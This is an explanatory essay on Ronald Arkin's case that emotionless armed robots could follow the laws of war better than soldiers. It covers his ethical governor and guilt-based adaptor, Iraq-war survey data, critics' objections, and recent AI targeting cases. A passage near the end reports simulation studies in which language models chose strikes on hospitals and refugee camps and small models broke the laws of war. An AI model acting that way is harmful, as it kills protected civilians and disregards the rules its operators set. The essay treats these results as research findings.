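# Ronald Arkin's ethical governor and the case that unemotional robots could be more ethical soldiers

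## Arkin's claim about robots and soldiers

Ronald Arkin is an American roboticist who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He argues that armed robots, built without fear, anger or a desire for revenge, could one day follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do. In the late 2000s, he and his students wrote software to show how such a robot might restrain itself. He says his concern is the safety of civilians, which is also the concern of people who want to ban these machines.

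Arkin's claim is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once a person has given them a task. He points out in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that the word "autonomous" does not imply free will. Weapons of a limited kind already fit the definition, such as the Phalanx gun on US Navy ships, which finds, tracks and fires on its targets by itself.

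### From an Army contract to a book

The US Army Research Office paid for the work under a three-year contract that began in July 2006. The final report to the Army, Arkin's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes two tasks. One was an online survey of roboticists, policymakers, military people and the general public. The typical respondent was a young, educated man who liked robots. Even so, 56% of the sample objected to an autonomous robot taking human life, and 66% wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier. The other task was to build software that limits what the robot may do, which Arkin called an artificial "conscience".

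Arkin set out the design in a 2007 technical report, 2008 conference papers, and a May 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. His 2010 journal article, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, condenses the argument about soldiers.

Arkin uses "ethical" narrowly, to mean that a robot follows the laws of war and its rules of engagement. He mostly leaves aside whether the war itself is just.

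The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs that limit how anyone may fight. They forbid killing prisoners, for example. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when its forces may or must use force in a given mission. They might allow a patrol to fire only if someone fires on it first.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, so a soldier may target a sniper in an upstairs window but not the family downstairs. Arkin calls the skill needed to do this "discrimination". Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage, so a commander may not destroy an occupied apartment block to kill one sniper. Military necessity concerns how much a target matters to the military aim. A bridge that carries the enemy's ammunition matters a good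 deal, while a footbridge far behind the front hardly matters. The law also forbids attacking a fighter who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture. The usual case is a rifleman who has dropped his weapon and raised his hands.

The software has four parts:

- The ethical governor checks each attack the robot proposes against coded rules and blocks those that fail.
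- A second component builds the same limits into the robot's ordinary behaviors, so that fewer unlawful attacks come up in the first place.
- The ethical adaptor raises a guilt value after unexpected harm and disables weapons as the value rises.
- The responsibility advisor has named people accept responsibility before a mission and for any override.

Arkin qualifies the claim heavily. He expects robots to be more ethical than soldiers, but not perfectly ethical. In the later essay he adds that this will come "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow, well-bounded situations where robots work alongside human troops. He has wars between states in mind and says the robots are not a short-term answer for current conflicts, which are typically counterinsurgencies. He describes his own prototype, which he tested in simulation, as baby steps.

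### Six reasons and five premises

Arkin gives six reasons why a robot could behave more ethically than a soldier. The first is that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether someone in a doorway has a gun may be killed if he waits to find out. A robot can wait, because if the person turns out to be armed, the army loses a machine. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, such as radar that penetrates walls, and no emotions to cloud their judgment.

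The fourth reason is that a robot need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to the story they already believe and to distort or neglect whatever contradicts it. Arkin reports that this was part of the reason the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot could also combine data from many sources faster than a person can. Finally, a robot working in a team with soldiers could watch everyone's conduct and report violations, and its presence alone might make people behave better.

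Only some of these arguments concern emotion. The points about sensors and data are predictions about engineering. An unarmed robot or a camera could do the monitoring. A remotely piloted aircraft already spares its crew the need to shoot first, because the crew is far from the danger. The advantage specific to an unemotional fighter is its lack of anger and panic, and this part of the case made Arkin's work famous.

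Laid out in order, the argument needs five premises:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war.
2. Fear, anger, revenge and the urge to survive cause much of this.
3. Robots will come to identify targets and weigh harm at least as well as soldiers do.
4. Removing these emotions removes no equal restraint on killing.
5. The fighter that breaks the law less often is the more ethical one, so using it is right.

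Premises 1 and 2 are claims about human beings, and the US Army has collected data that bear on both.

### How often soldiers break the rules

Arkin's main evidence is the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), a study requested by the commanding general in Iraq. Between 28 August and 3 October 2006, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines filled in an anonymous survey, which for the first time included questions about battlefield ethics. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), an Army news release, gives the best-known result: about 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant hitting or kicking them, or damaging or destroying Iraqi property, when it was not necessary.

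Arkin also cites the same survey's findings that 17 percent agreed troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and that well over a third would allow torture, whether to save a comrade or to get important information. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

The rate across the whole force was probably lower than these numbers suggest. The Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008) describes the weaknesses of the following year's survey, which used a nearly identical sampling design. Both surveys mainly targeted line companies, the units that do the fighting. For the 2007 survey, local leaders and medical staff picked the companies and individuals to suit the day's missions, so the sample was not random and did not represent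 all soldiers in Iraq. Officials said in 2007 that they had chosen the units with the most combat for MHAT IV, according to Jelinek's Associated Press story, *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* (2007). This skew matters less for Arkin's purposes because front-line soldiers are the people an armed robot would fight beside or replace.

The answers are also self-reports. Nobody had validated the ethics questions, and each respondent decided privately what counted as "necessary". Some will have concealed what they did, even in an anonymous survey. The 17% figure measures an opinion, and the MHAT V team cautioned that attitudes are only weakly tied to behavior. Even the simple counts vary slightly. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) put property damage alone at 13% of the soldiers in the 2006 survey and physical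 blows at 6%, with 14% and 6% a year later.

A bigger problem is that none of the five questions about conduct in MHAT IV covered killing. Arkin defines an atrocity as the killing of a civilian or of a former combatant who is *hors de combat*, so MHAT IV did not count any atrocities by his definition.

Arkin takes his evidence on killings from the Vietnam War, citing a 1975 study by Strayer and Ellenhorn. All the men from heavy combat, a third of those from moderate combat and 8% of those from light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. Arkin calls the numbers staggering, but they combine witnesses with killers. If one man shoots a prisoner in front of his platoon, thirty people can truthfully answer yes.

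So premise 1 holds, though in a weaker form than Arkin's. Nobody in this debate denies that soldiers commit war crimes. *Taming America's Warriors* (2025), a Marine Corps University Press study of US land forces between 1943 and 2006, treats violence against noncombatants as a persistent feature of war. In surveys from Iraq, about one front-line soldier in ten admitted to hitting noncombatants or destroying property needlessly. The surveys do not measure how often soldiers kill unlawfully, which is the rate a lethal robot would have to beat. They also come from a counterinsurgency, a kind of war Arkin excludes from his proposal for robots.

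### What makes them do it

The same survey is the main support for premise 2. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. The increase was similar for soldiers who had seen heavy combat and for those who screened positive for a mental-health problem.

Suppose that anger causes the whole of that difference, and that half the troops are angry. If the calm half mistreat civilians at a rate of 7% and the angry half at 14%, the overall rate is 10.5%. Calming everybody down would bring it to 7%. That is a cut of one third, and two thirds of the mistreatment would have happened anyway. Even if every soldier were angry, the cut could not be more than half. (A soldier with low anger still has some, so a machine with none might do better than this.)

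Anger may well not cause the whole difference. Heavy fighting makes troops angry, but it also puts them among civilians, which gives them the opportunity to mistreat someone. The misconduct could even come before the anger. In *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a reply to Congress, the Department of Defense held that a mental-health cause of ethics violations "has not been established". It thought it more likely that troops sometimes do things in combat and feel guilt or depression afterwards. The Department had an interest in defending its own training, but the point is fair, because a survey that asks about mood and conduct at the same time can't show which came first.

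The MHAT V team later found that 19.1% of soldiers who screened positive for a mental-health problem reported damaging property needlessly, against 9.9% of the rest, even after adjusting for hours spent outside the base. Warner and colleagues also adjusted for combat exposure. In their sample of 421 soldiers, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) was initially associated with about four times the odds of mistreating noncombatants. After the adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.00, meaning no association, while combat exposure remained a strong predictor.

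*Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013) compared several predictors of unethical conduct at once. Aggression had by far the largest weight, at 0.30, followed by witnessing atrocities (0.14), fighting (0.13) and PTSD (0.04). This somewhat supports Arkin, since aggression is much closer than trauma to the anger he wants to leave out of robots. But it's still a correlation, and the study also examined whether unethical conduct is just a proxy for aggression. To the extent that it is, aggression doesn't explain very much.

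The evidence most awkward for premise 2 comes from Arkin's own article, which gives two lists of causes. The first, drawn mostly from military writers, has eleven explanations for war crimes by combat troops. They include revenge for lost comrades, frustration, and pleasure in the power of killing, but many of the others describe a badly run army: unclear orders, weak leadership after too much turnover, poor training, too few people, and pressure from above for a high body count. *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics* similarly treats low levels of training and poor unit discipline as key indicators of misconduct.

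The second list, from Hugo Slim's book *Killing Civilians*, gives more calculated motives. Armed groups kill civilians because it helps them win, because they want to punish a population and make it obey, because they are the weaker side, because looting pays, or because the victims might take up arms later. Both lists include revenge, but neither includes fear, even though much of the case for a robot that need not protect itself depends on it.

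Arkin answers that such forms of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence and likely to remain so. He is probably right about the robot, but its commander could still think this way. A general who wants a valley emptied of its people needs troops to be obedient but doesn't need them to be angry, and a machine without emotions would carry out a criminal policy. Arkin himself reports that American combat commanders in Vietnam saw the laws of war as "unnecessary" and "unrealistic".

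Arkin can reply that the ethical governor would refuse an unlawful attack no matter who ordered it. If it worked, that would be a real protection. But it would come from the rules in the code and the people who write and guard them, and the robot's lack of emotion would contribute little.

Drone crews are another hard case for the premise. Arkin mentions abuses involving the Predator and Reaper aircraft, whose operators may sit almost half a world away from the people they kill, so fear for their own lives can't be the cause. He worries instead about "numbed killing", a problem of too little feeling, in which distance lets people forget that the targets are human.

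The remaining part of premise 2 is plausible enough for the acts that MHAT IV counted, such as kicking a bystander or smashing up a house after the patrol has lost a friend, but it has very little support when applied to the planned killing of civilians.

### Whether training can change soldiers

Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal human beings to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, "even when trained". He has some evidence for this. In MHAT IV, 28% of soldiers and 31% of Marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite having received ethics training. A year later, MHAT V found that soldiers rated their training more highly but that their reported conduct was largely unchanged, except that a smaller share said their unit "modified" the rules of engagement.

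That lack of progress prompted the general commanding one of the divisions in Iraq to try a new training program. It took 60 to 90 minutes. Officers showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and used a script to lead a discussion of each. Each leader taught his immediate subordinates, who then taught theirs. An infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers went through the program between December 2007 and January 2008, roughly halfway through a fifteen-month deployment. To measure its effect, Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it.

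| Soldiers who reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Needlessly damaging or destroying property | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Needlessly hitting or kicking a noncombatant | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Seeing a comrade mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Facing ethical situations they did not know how to handle | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Being willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent | 41.6% | 64.4% |

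The fall in blows could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the other changes in the table are too large for that. Property damage fell by 63%, more than calming every soldier could achieve in the calculation above.

There are reasons to discount this finding. The study had no control group, and the two samples were separate, so nobody could follow individual soldiers from one survey to the next. Soldiers may also report better conduct than they practice when their own officers have just told them the right answer. The second survey came about a year into the tour, and the MHAT V team had found that unethical behavior declined in the last four months of a deployment, which might account for part of the drop. But Warner and colleagues cite an analysis of the same 2007 data that associated more time in Iraq with worse conduct. They also note that the trained group had been through more combat,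 which should have raised its figures for unethical conduct.

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with a proper control group. In 2014, Thompson and Jetly were still arguing for adding ethical scenarios to high-intensity field exercises to supplement traditional military ethics teaching.

One uncontrolled study can't show that training would solve the problem, and 5% of the trained soldiers still admitted to wrecking property for no reason. But the study is evidence against the idea that human nature fixes the rate of misconduct, because similar soldiers in the same war reported quite different conduct after an hour or so of training with their own officers, which included film clips. This makes the human record a poor fixed standard for robots, since a machine that behaved better than the soldiers of 2006 might not behave better than those who had the training.

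## How the ethical governor permits or blocks an attack

The ethical governor is a checkpoint between the robot's weapons and the behavioral controller, Arkin's term for the software that proposes what the robot should do next. It is named after James Watt's governor, which was meant to keep a steam engine within safe bounds. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe their version as largely a "bolt-on component". The controller proposes a response, written ρ, and the governor passes it on if it belongs to the set of ethical lethal responses. Otherwise the governor blocks the attack by replacing ρ with the null response, ø, or with an acceptable alternative.

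### From sensor data to a decision

Recognition software first gives each object a class, such as "combatant", and a level of certainty. People set the minimum certainty for each class before the mission. The governor combines this information with maps and mission orders to produce logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the orders allow attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It rebuilds these statements every time the controller proposes an attack.

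The governor then fetches its rules, which Arkin calls constraints. Each one is either a prohibition on firing or an obligation to fire. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, and obligations come only from the rules of engagement. The laws of war sit in a long-term store that nobody can change without special two-key permission, while each mission's rules of engagement go into a short-term one. This is one of the prototype's prohibitions:

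| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings used for religion, art or science |
| Status | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The descriptions let a person read why the robot held its fire. The program reasons with the last line, which is true when the robot has identified a target that is close to a cultural landmark.

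Someone must first authorize lethal force and accept responsibility for it, and there must be some military necessity. The program then checks whether the identification is certain enough. If it isn't, the robot can maneuver for a better look. The program next checks every active prohibition, and a single violation blocks the attack. After that, at least one obligation must hold, meaning that the robot's orders must require it to fire. This makes the robot more restricted than a soldier, who may often fire at a lawful target without being required to. However, a broad order such as "enemy convoys must be engaged" makes this a weak restriction.

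If the attack gets this far, the program looks for a way to carry it out. The prototype was a simulated drone with a choice of weapons that included a chain gun, Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs. The program starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards any point that would break a prohibition, for example because the blast would damage a hospital. For the rest it estimates the casualties and structural damage, a total that the code labels "carnage", and keeps the point with the least. It then compares the result with this table:

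| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

If the best release point would still cause too much harm, the program moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon is left to try, it blocks the attack. Whichever step fails, the governor reports the reason to the robot's planning software and the human operator so they can look for another plan.

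The search stops at the first weapon that passes. This means it finds the least harmful way to use the most effective acceptable weapon, which may not be the least harmful attack available. For a target with a necessity of 5, the table permits any amount of collateral damage, so only the prohibitions can protect civilians. Arkin's team described the numbers in the table and the weapon statistics as purely hypothetical.

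### A funeral and a convoy

In 2009 Arkin and his students demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, a robot simulator. A drone flew along a set route with orders to attack enemy soldiers, convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. The researchers set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block. There were no known high-priority targets in the area, so they set the military necessity at 2.

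In the first case, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the controller proposes an attack. The governor generates statements that the drone has identified the target and that the target is a group of soldiers, inside the kill zone and near a cultural landmark. These statements meet the conditions of the cultural-property prohibition, so the governor blocks the attack before checking the obligations or choosing a weapon.

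The prohibition that stopped the attack applied to the cemetery, so the same soldiers burying a friend in an open field would not have triggered it. The team had also decided that a cemetery is a cultural landmark and that being near one is enough to prohibit an attack, although the law they were coding protects the cultural property itself. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, points out that the law derived from just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when and how to fight, is arguably not detailed enough to program. Someone has to fill in the missing details, and in this case the programmers did.

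In the second, harder case, the drone identifies an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The attack violates no prohibition at first, and the obligation to engage convoys applies, so the program begins its search with the GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb. Some release points would damage the hospital, which a prohibition rules out. Others would damage the apartment building, which is more harm than the target's necessity allows. The program eventually finds a point that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The table permits low collateral damage at necessity 2, so the governor lets the drone attack.

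A Hellfire missile might have spared the taxi, because in the prototype's figures it harms noncombatants within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. But it was rated only 20% effective against a small convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb, and once the program had approved the bomb, it did not have to try a smaller weapon.

Suppose a person had set the military necessity in the convoy case to 1 and everything else stayed the same. The table would then permit only attacks with no collateral damage, so it would forbid the bomb drop that endangers the taxi. The program would try the Hellfires next, and the governor would block the attack unless one of them could destroy the convoy without harming anyone else.

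The simulation also supplied the governor with its facts, so the drone didn't have to identify the soldiers in the cemetery or the taxi from a shaky video feed. The two cases therefore tested the program's logic but not premise 3, the claim about how well robots will identify targets and weigh harm. Arkin and colleagues assume accurate identification and admit that it is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They still expect better sensors and faster processing to let machines outperform people eventually.

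### Recognizing who may be attacked

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics who wants a ban on these weapons, thinks this assumption hides most of the problem. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, calls the governor a "back-end system", because it relies entirely on information from sensing systems that other people have yet to invent. By itself it can't tell a baby from a wounded soldier. (Sharkey also writes that the governor has no inference engine, which is wrong, since the prototype used a logic interpreter written in the programming language Lisp. But the interpreter can only reason from the statements it receives.)

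Sharkey's second objection is that nobody has a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and its 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. This objection has weakened since 2012 because it assumes that a person must write the definition down, whereas modern AI systems learn categories from examples. The remaining problem is that a person's status often isn't visible.

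Better cameras and software may let a machine tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, but it could identify a gun or a tank perfectly and still be wrong about whether it may fire. The philosopher Robert Sparrow notes in *Robots and respect* (2016) that men in many conflict zones carry guns as a matter of honor, so an armed man may be a civilian. There are also decommissioned tanks in playgrounds, where children climb on them.

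Surrender and injury are harder still. If an identified target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor's rule is that the robot reclassifies him as a noncombatant and calls friendly forces to take him prisoner. To apply this rule, the system has to detect the surrender or injury. An unconscious soldier can look much like one lying in ambush, and a warship that is barely afloat may have the same radar profile as one that can fight. Sparrow considers giving every combatant a "surrender beacon", but this wouldn't help a soldier who passed out before he could switch it on.

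Arkin's point about self-preservation has some merit here. A robot that is unsure about a man on the ground can go closer and risk being shot, which is a lot to ask of a nineteen-year-old soldier. This works only if the robot detects its own uncertainty and the soldiers fighting beside it are also able to wait.

### Easy and hard proportionality

The other half of premise 3 is about weighing harm. Sharkey separates an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to minimize collateral damage, and the US military already had software for this, known as "bugsplat". If a target were near a school with 200 children in it, the software might find a bomb that kills fifty of them instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack the target at all.

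The governor's search over weapons and release points solves the easy problem. The governor uses its table to answer the hard one, but the answer depends on the necessity score that people enter, as the second run of the convoy shows. Sparrow lists some of what a proper judgment would have to take into account: the advantage the attack is meant to bring, other ways of getting it, what happens if nobody attacks now, and whether the chance will come again. Most of this changes during a battle, and a score from 1 to 5 fixed before takeoff can't reflect those changes.

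Arkin could say that a human commander should make the judgment and the machine should apply it. Sharkey also wants accountable commanders to make these decisions, but he wants them to weigh the actual situation. A commander who sets a necessity score in advance can't do that, because he hasn't seen the taxi when he sets it.

Sparrow objects more generally that the governor treats ethics as a set of clear rules with a clear ranking for when they clash. Real moral judgment, he argues, needs concepts such as intention, rights and justice, and a grasp of why murder is a great evil. He doesn't think a human supervisor solves this, because a machine that can't judge hard cases can't be trusted to notice which cases are hard and call for help. Much of this doesn't apply to Arkin's claim, because he uses the word "ethical" so narrowly. But even the rule on proportionality depends on what counts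 as "excessive", and deciding that takes some of the judgment Sparrow describes.

Fleischman goes further in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, concluding that an ethical governor is impossible because combat is too fluid to describe completely in a formal system. But this argument would also rule out ethical soldiers, who don't have a complete description of the battle either, and premise 3 only requires the robot to do as well as they do.

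### Narrow missions

Arkin's main reply to his critics is to limit the missions robots would be given. In a later published debate, he recommends them only for specialized missions with "bounded morality", meaning that a robot has to meet moral standards only in the situations it was designed for. His examples are clearing rooms, fighting snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarized zone.

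Sparrow accepts much of this. A robot hunting submarines is unlikely to hit civilians, because few are underwater. Aircraft, tanks and mobile artillery mostly have distinctive shapes and radar or infrared signatures, and he says existing systems can reliably tell them apart from civilian vehicles. He thinks robots might even do better than people in these areas, and says the claim that they never could "simply looks false". But he still sees no good way for robots to recognize a crew that is out of the fight.

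But Sparrow lists only machines, while most of Arkin's specialized missions involve people on foot. A robot clearing a room may have to tell a gunman from a family, which Sparrow thinks robots won't be able to do for the foreseeable future.

This is a problem for the whole argument, because the troops who admitted misconduct in the Iraq surveys dealt with civilians face to face, and a robot that hunts submarines doesn't replace any of them. Premise 3 is therefore least believable in the kinds of fighting where anger and revenge do the most damage to civilians.

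### What AI systems can do now

Much of this debate took place before armed forces used modern AI to find targets. The US military has done so since December 2017 through Project Maven, which trains software to detect people and vehicles in drone footage and other images. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, during which Maven's software picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the arm of a third. The survivor said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim.

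The software detected a real vehicle better than people had. That didn't establish whether the men inside were combatants, and if the survivor's account is true, the better detection got his friends killed. Shabibi also looked at the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The number of strikes the software assisted remains classified, so it's hard to say much more.

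Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are more relevant to weighing harm because they can work directly with legal language. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. The best models averaged about 95% and the worst 81%, with weaker results on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. But the questions mostly test knowledge of the rules. One describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which is the hard problem.

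A model may also break rules that it can state correctly. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts, each with six countries controlled by copies of one model. Every turn, each country picked from a list of 30 actions, five of which were strikes on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. At least one country chose such a strike in about a sixth of the runs with Gemini 2.5, a third with GPT-4o and two thirds with LLaMA 3.1. The list named the targets, so misidentification can't explain these choices. Drinkall doesn't claim that versions adapted for military use would behave the same way.

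This result supports Arkin's design. A separate program that checked every proposed attack against a fixed ban on attacking hospitals would have stopped the hospital strikes, whatever the model's reasoning.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding of these tests, uses 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with legal dilemmas such as human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. The leading closed models mostly complied with the law, but small models that could run on a battlefield device broke it in nearly 70% of cases. The models did much worse when the researchers removed information, and broke the law less often when made to reason step by step. The small models' failures matter for Arkin's robots because a robot that has lost its radio link can only use the models it carries.

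None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so they probably understate how well AI can now handle legal questions. The weighing half of premise 3 looks much more plausible than it did when Sharkey and Sparrow were writing. But the models worked from written descriptions of the battlefield, just as the governor worked from facts that the simulator supplied, so a person or sensor still has to provide an accurate description.

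### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), an analysis for Newsweek, reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The attacking forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and speeds up targeting. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI.

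The Pentagon had not released its findings on the causes by late November, and nobody has shown that the weapon was autonomous. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. It also reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision.

Suppose the reports of outdated intelligence are right and an ethical governor had checked the strike. A rule against attacking schools would have helped only if the data showed a school. If the data showed a military building, the governor would have found no violation and greatly underestimated civilian casualties. It could then have approved the attack even though its logic was correct and anger played no part.

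Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies current military tasks can speed up this type of error. Arkin hopes robots will make fewer such errors, since they need not be prone to the scenario fulfilment that he partly blames for the Vincennes shooting down an airliner. But Fleischman puts much of the blame on software. The ship's system had reused a tracking label that had recently belonged to a fighter coming in to land, so the climbing airliner seemed to be a descending warplane. If that's right, the crew's mistake was to trust a machine that had bad data.

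Checking the data addresses the problem more directly than removing emotion does. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since Minab and now uses AI more to verify intelligence. Arkin's design allows for a similar check, in which outside intelligence would raise or lower the robot's confidence in a target before the governor applied any rules, but he left the method for later.

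## Guilt as a number, and the loss of compassion

Premise 4 is that removing fear and anger from a fighter does not remove an equal restraint on killing. Arkin himself complicates this premise, because he wants robots without fear and anger but thinks they may need other emotions. Arkin and colleagues write that a "truly ethical" machine may require emotions "at some level", an idea they take from a 2006 paper by Allen, Wallach and Smit. *Moral Emotions for Robots* quotes the relevant passage, which contrasts the Stoic view that emotions are irrelevant and dangerous to ethical decisions with later research on emotional intelligence, which holds that rational behavior depends on emotional input.

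The conflict is smaller than it looks because Arkin wants only some emotions. He works from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's list of moral emotions, which includes contempt, anger and disgust at other people, shame and guilt about oneself, compassion for those who suffer, and gratitude. Arkin leaves out anger and chooses guilt for his military robot. He prefers guilt to shame because an agent that feels guilt condemns a particular act rather than itself, which leaves it room to do better.

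Arkin's "guilt" is a stored number that goes up after a mistake and limits what the robot may do next. He says outright that the robot has no internal sense of guilt as a human might. A gunner who shells a house by mistake might feel sick about it and take more care the next day. A program could copy the extra care without the sickness by using the stored number. The army could also get the extra care with a rule that any gunner who hits a house must stop firing until an officer has looked into it. For compassion, Arkin relies on rules.

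### How the adaptor works

*An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) presented the first prototype. Guilt can rise when an operator or other friendly personnel criticize what the robot did, or through the robot's own checks. After each attack, the robot estimates the harm from its sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. The adaptor compares this estimate with the governor's forecast, separately for noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings. If the estimate exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, guilt rises. The designers can set the margin at zero, so that a single unexpected death raises guilt.

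To decide how far it goes up, Arkin's team adapted a formula by the psychologists Smits and De Boeck, who had modeled the probability P that a given person feels guilty in a given situation:

logit(P) = a(β − θ)

The logit is a function that stretches probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, over the whole number line. Arkin's team dropped it and used the right-hand side as an amount:

Guilt = a(β − θ)

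Here β is the power of the situation to cause guilt, and θ is a threshold that people set for each robot before the mission. The scaling factor a lies between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the mission becomes more important. To find β, the adaptor multiplies each of four counts by a weight, adds them up, and adds a further term, τ, which comes from operator input. The prototype used these weights:

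| What the adaptor counts | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 25 |

The infinite weight means that one friendly casualty takes the robot straight to maximum guilt.

The adaptor adds each new amount of guilt to a running total, which can only rise during a mission unless an operator overrides it. Each class of weapon has its own threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons, so the robot loses the use of its bombs before its gun. When the total reaches its maximum, the robot can still do reconnaissance, but it can't fire any weapon until people have reviewed the mission or an operator overrides the adaptor, explicitly takes responsibility and submits to an outside review.

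### Two misjudged attacks

Arkin's team tested this in simulation with an unmanned helicopter that patrolled between two kill zones. It carried guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. The team set the maximum guilt at 100 and the mission's military necessity at medium, which makes *a* equal to 0.75.

In the first kill zone the helicopter bombs an enemy unit, having forecast no harm to civilians or their property. Ground forces then discover that the bomb killed two noncombatants, and the robot detects bad damage to a civilian building nearby. The adaptor calculates:

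0.75 × (2×1 + 1×50 + 1×25) = 57.75

The 2 is the number of dead. Each 1 is a forecasting error of a single step, from no harm to a low level of harm. Neither θ nor τ appears in the published calculation, which amounts to setting both to zero. (The term for friendly casualties does appear, as 0 × ∞. Strictly speaking this is undefined, but the team counts it as zero.)

The guilt total of 57.75 exceeds the threshold for bombs, so the adaptor disables them. In the second kill zone the helicopter has to use its Hellfire missiles, and again it kills noncombatants it had not forecast. Guilt reaches 100, and the helicopter loses all its weapons.

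The same harm would score 77 on a mission of low necessity, where a is 1, and 38.5 on one of high necessity, where a is 0.5. If the robot repeated the first mistake exactly, its guilt score would reach 100 on the second attack at low or medium necessity, but only on the third at high necessity. The adaptor, like the governor, therefore gives less protection to civilians near an important target.

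The guilt value depends far more on forecasting error than on deaths. Of the 57.75, the error in forecasting casualties contributes 37.5, the error about the building 18.75, and the two deaths themselves only 1.5. If the governor had forecast the two deaths and allowed them, they would have added at most 1.5, and perhaps nothing, since the robot's own checks add guilt only when the harm exceeds the forecast. Even at 0.75 per death, the robot would have to kill 134 civilians, all of them forecast, to reach the maximum.

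This is sensible engineering. The governor approves attacks based on its forecasts, so a bad forecast is a reason to distrust the next approval, and a robot with smaller weapons will do less damage if it is wrong again. But this isn't much like human guilt. A commander who knowingly accepts two civilian deaths may feel worse than one who caused the same deaths without knowing anyone was there.

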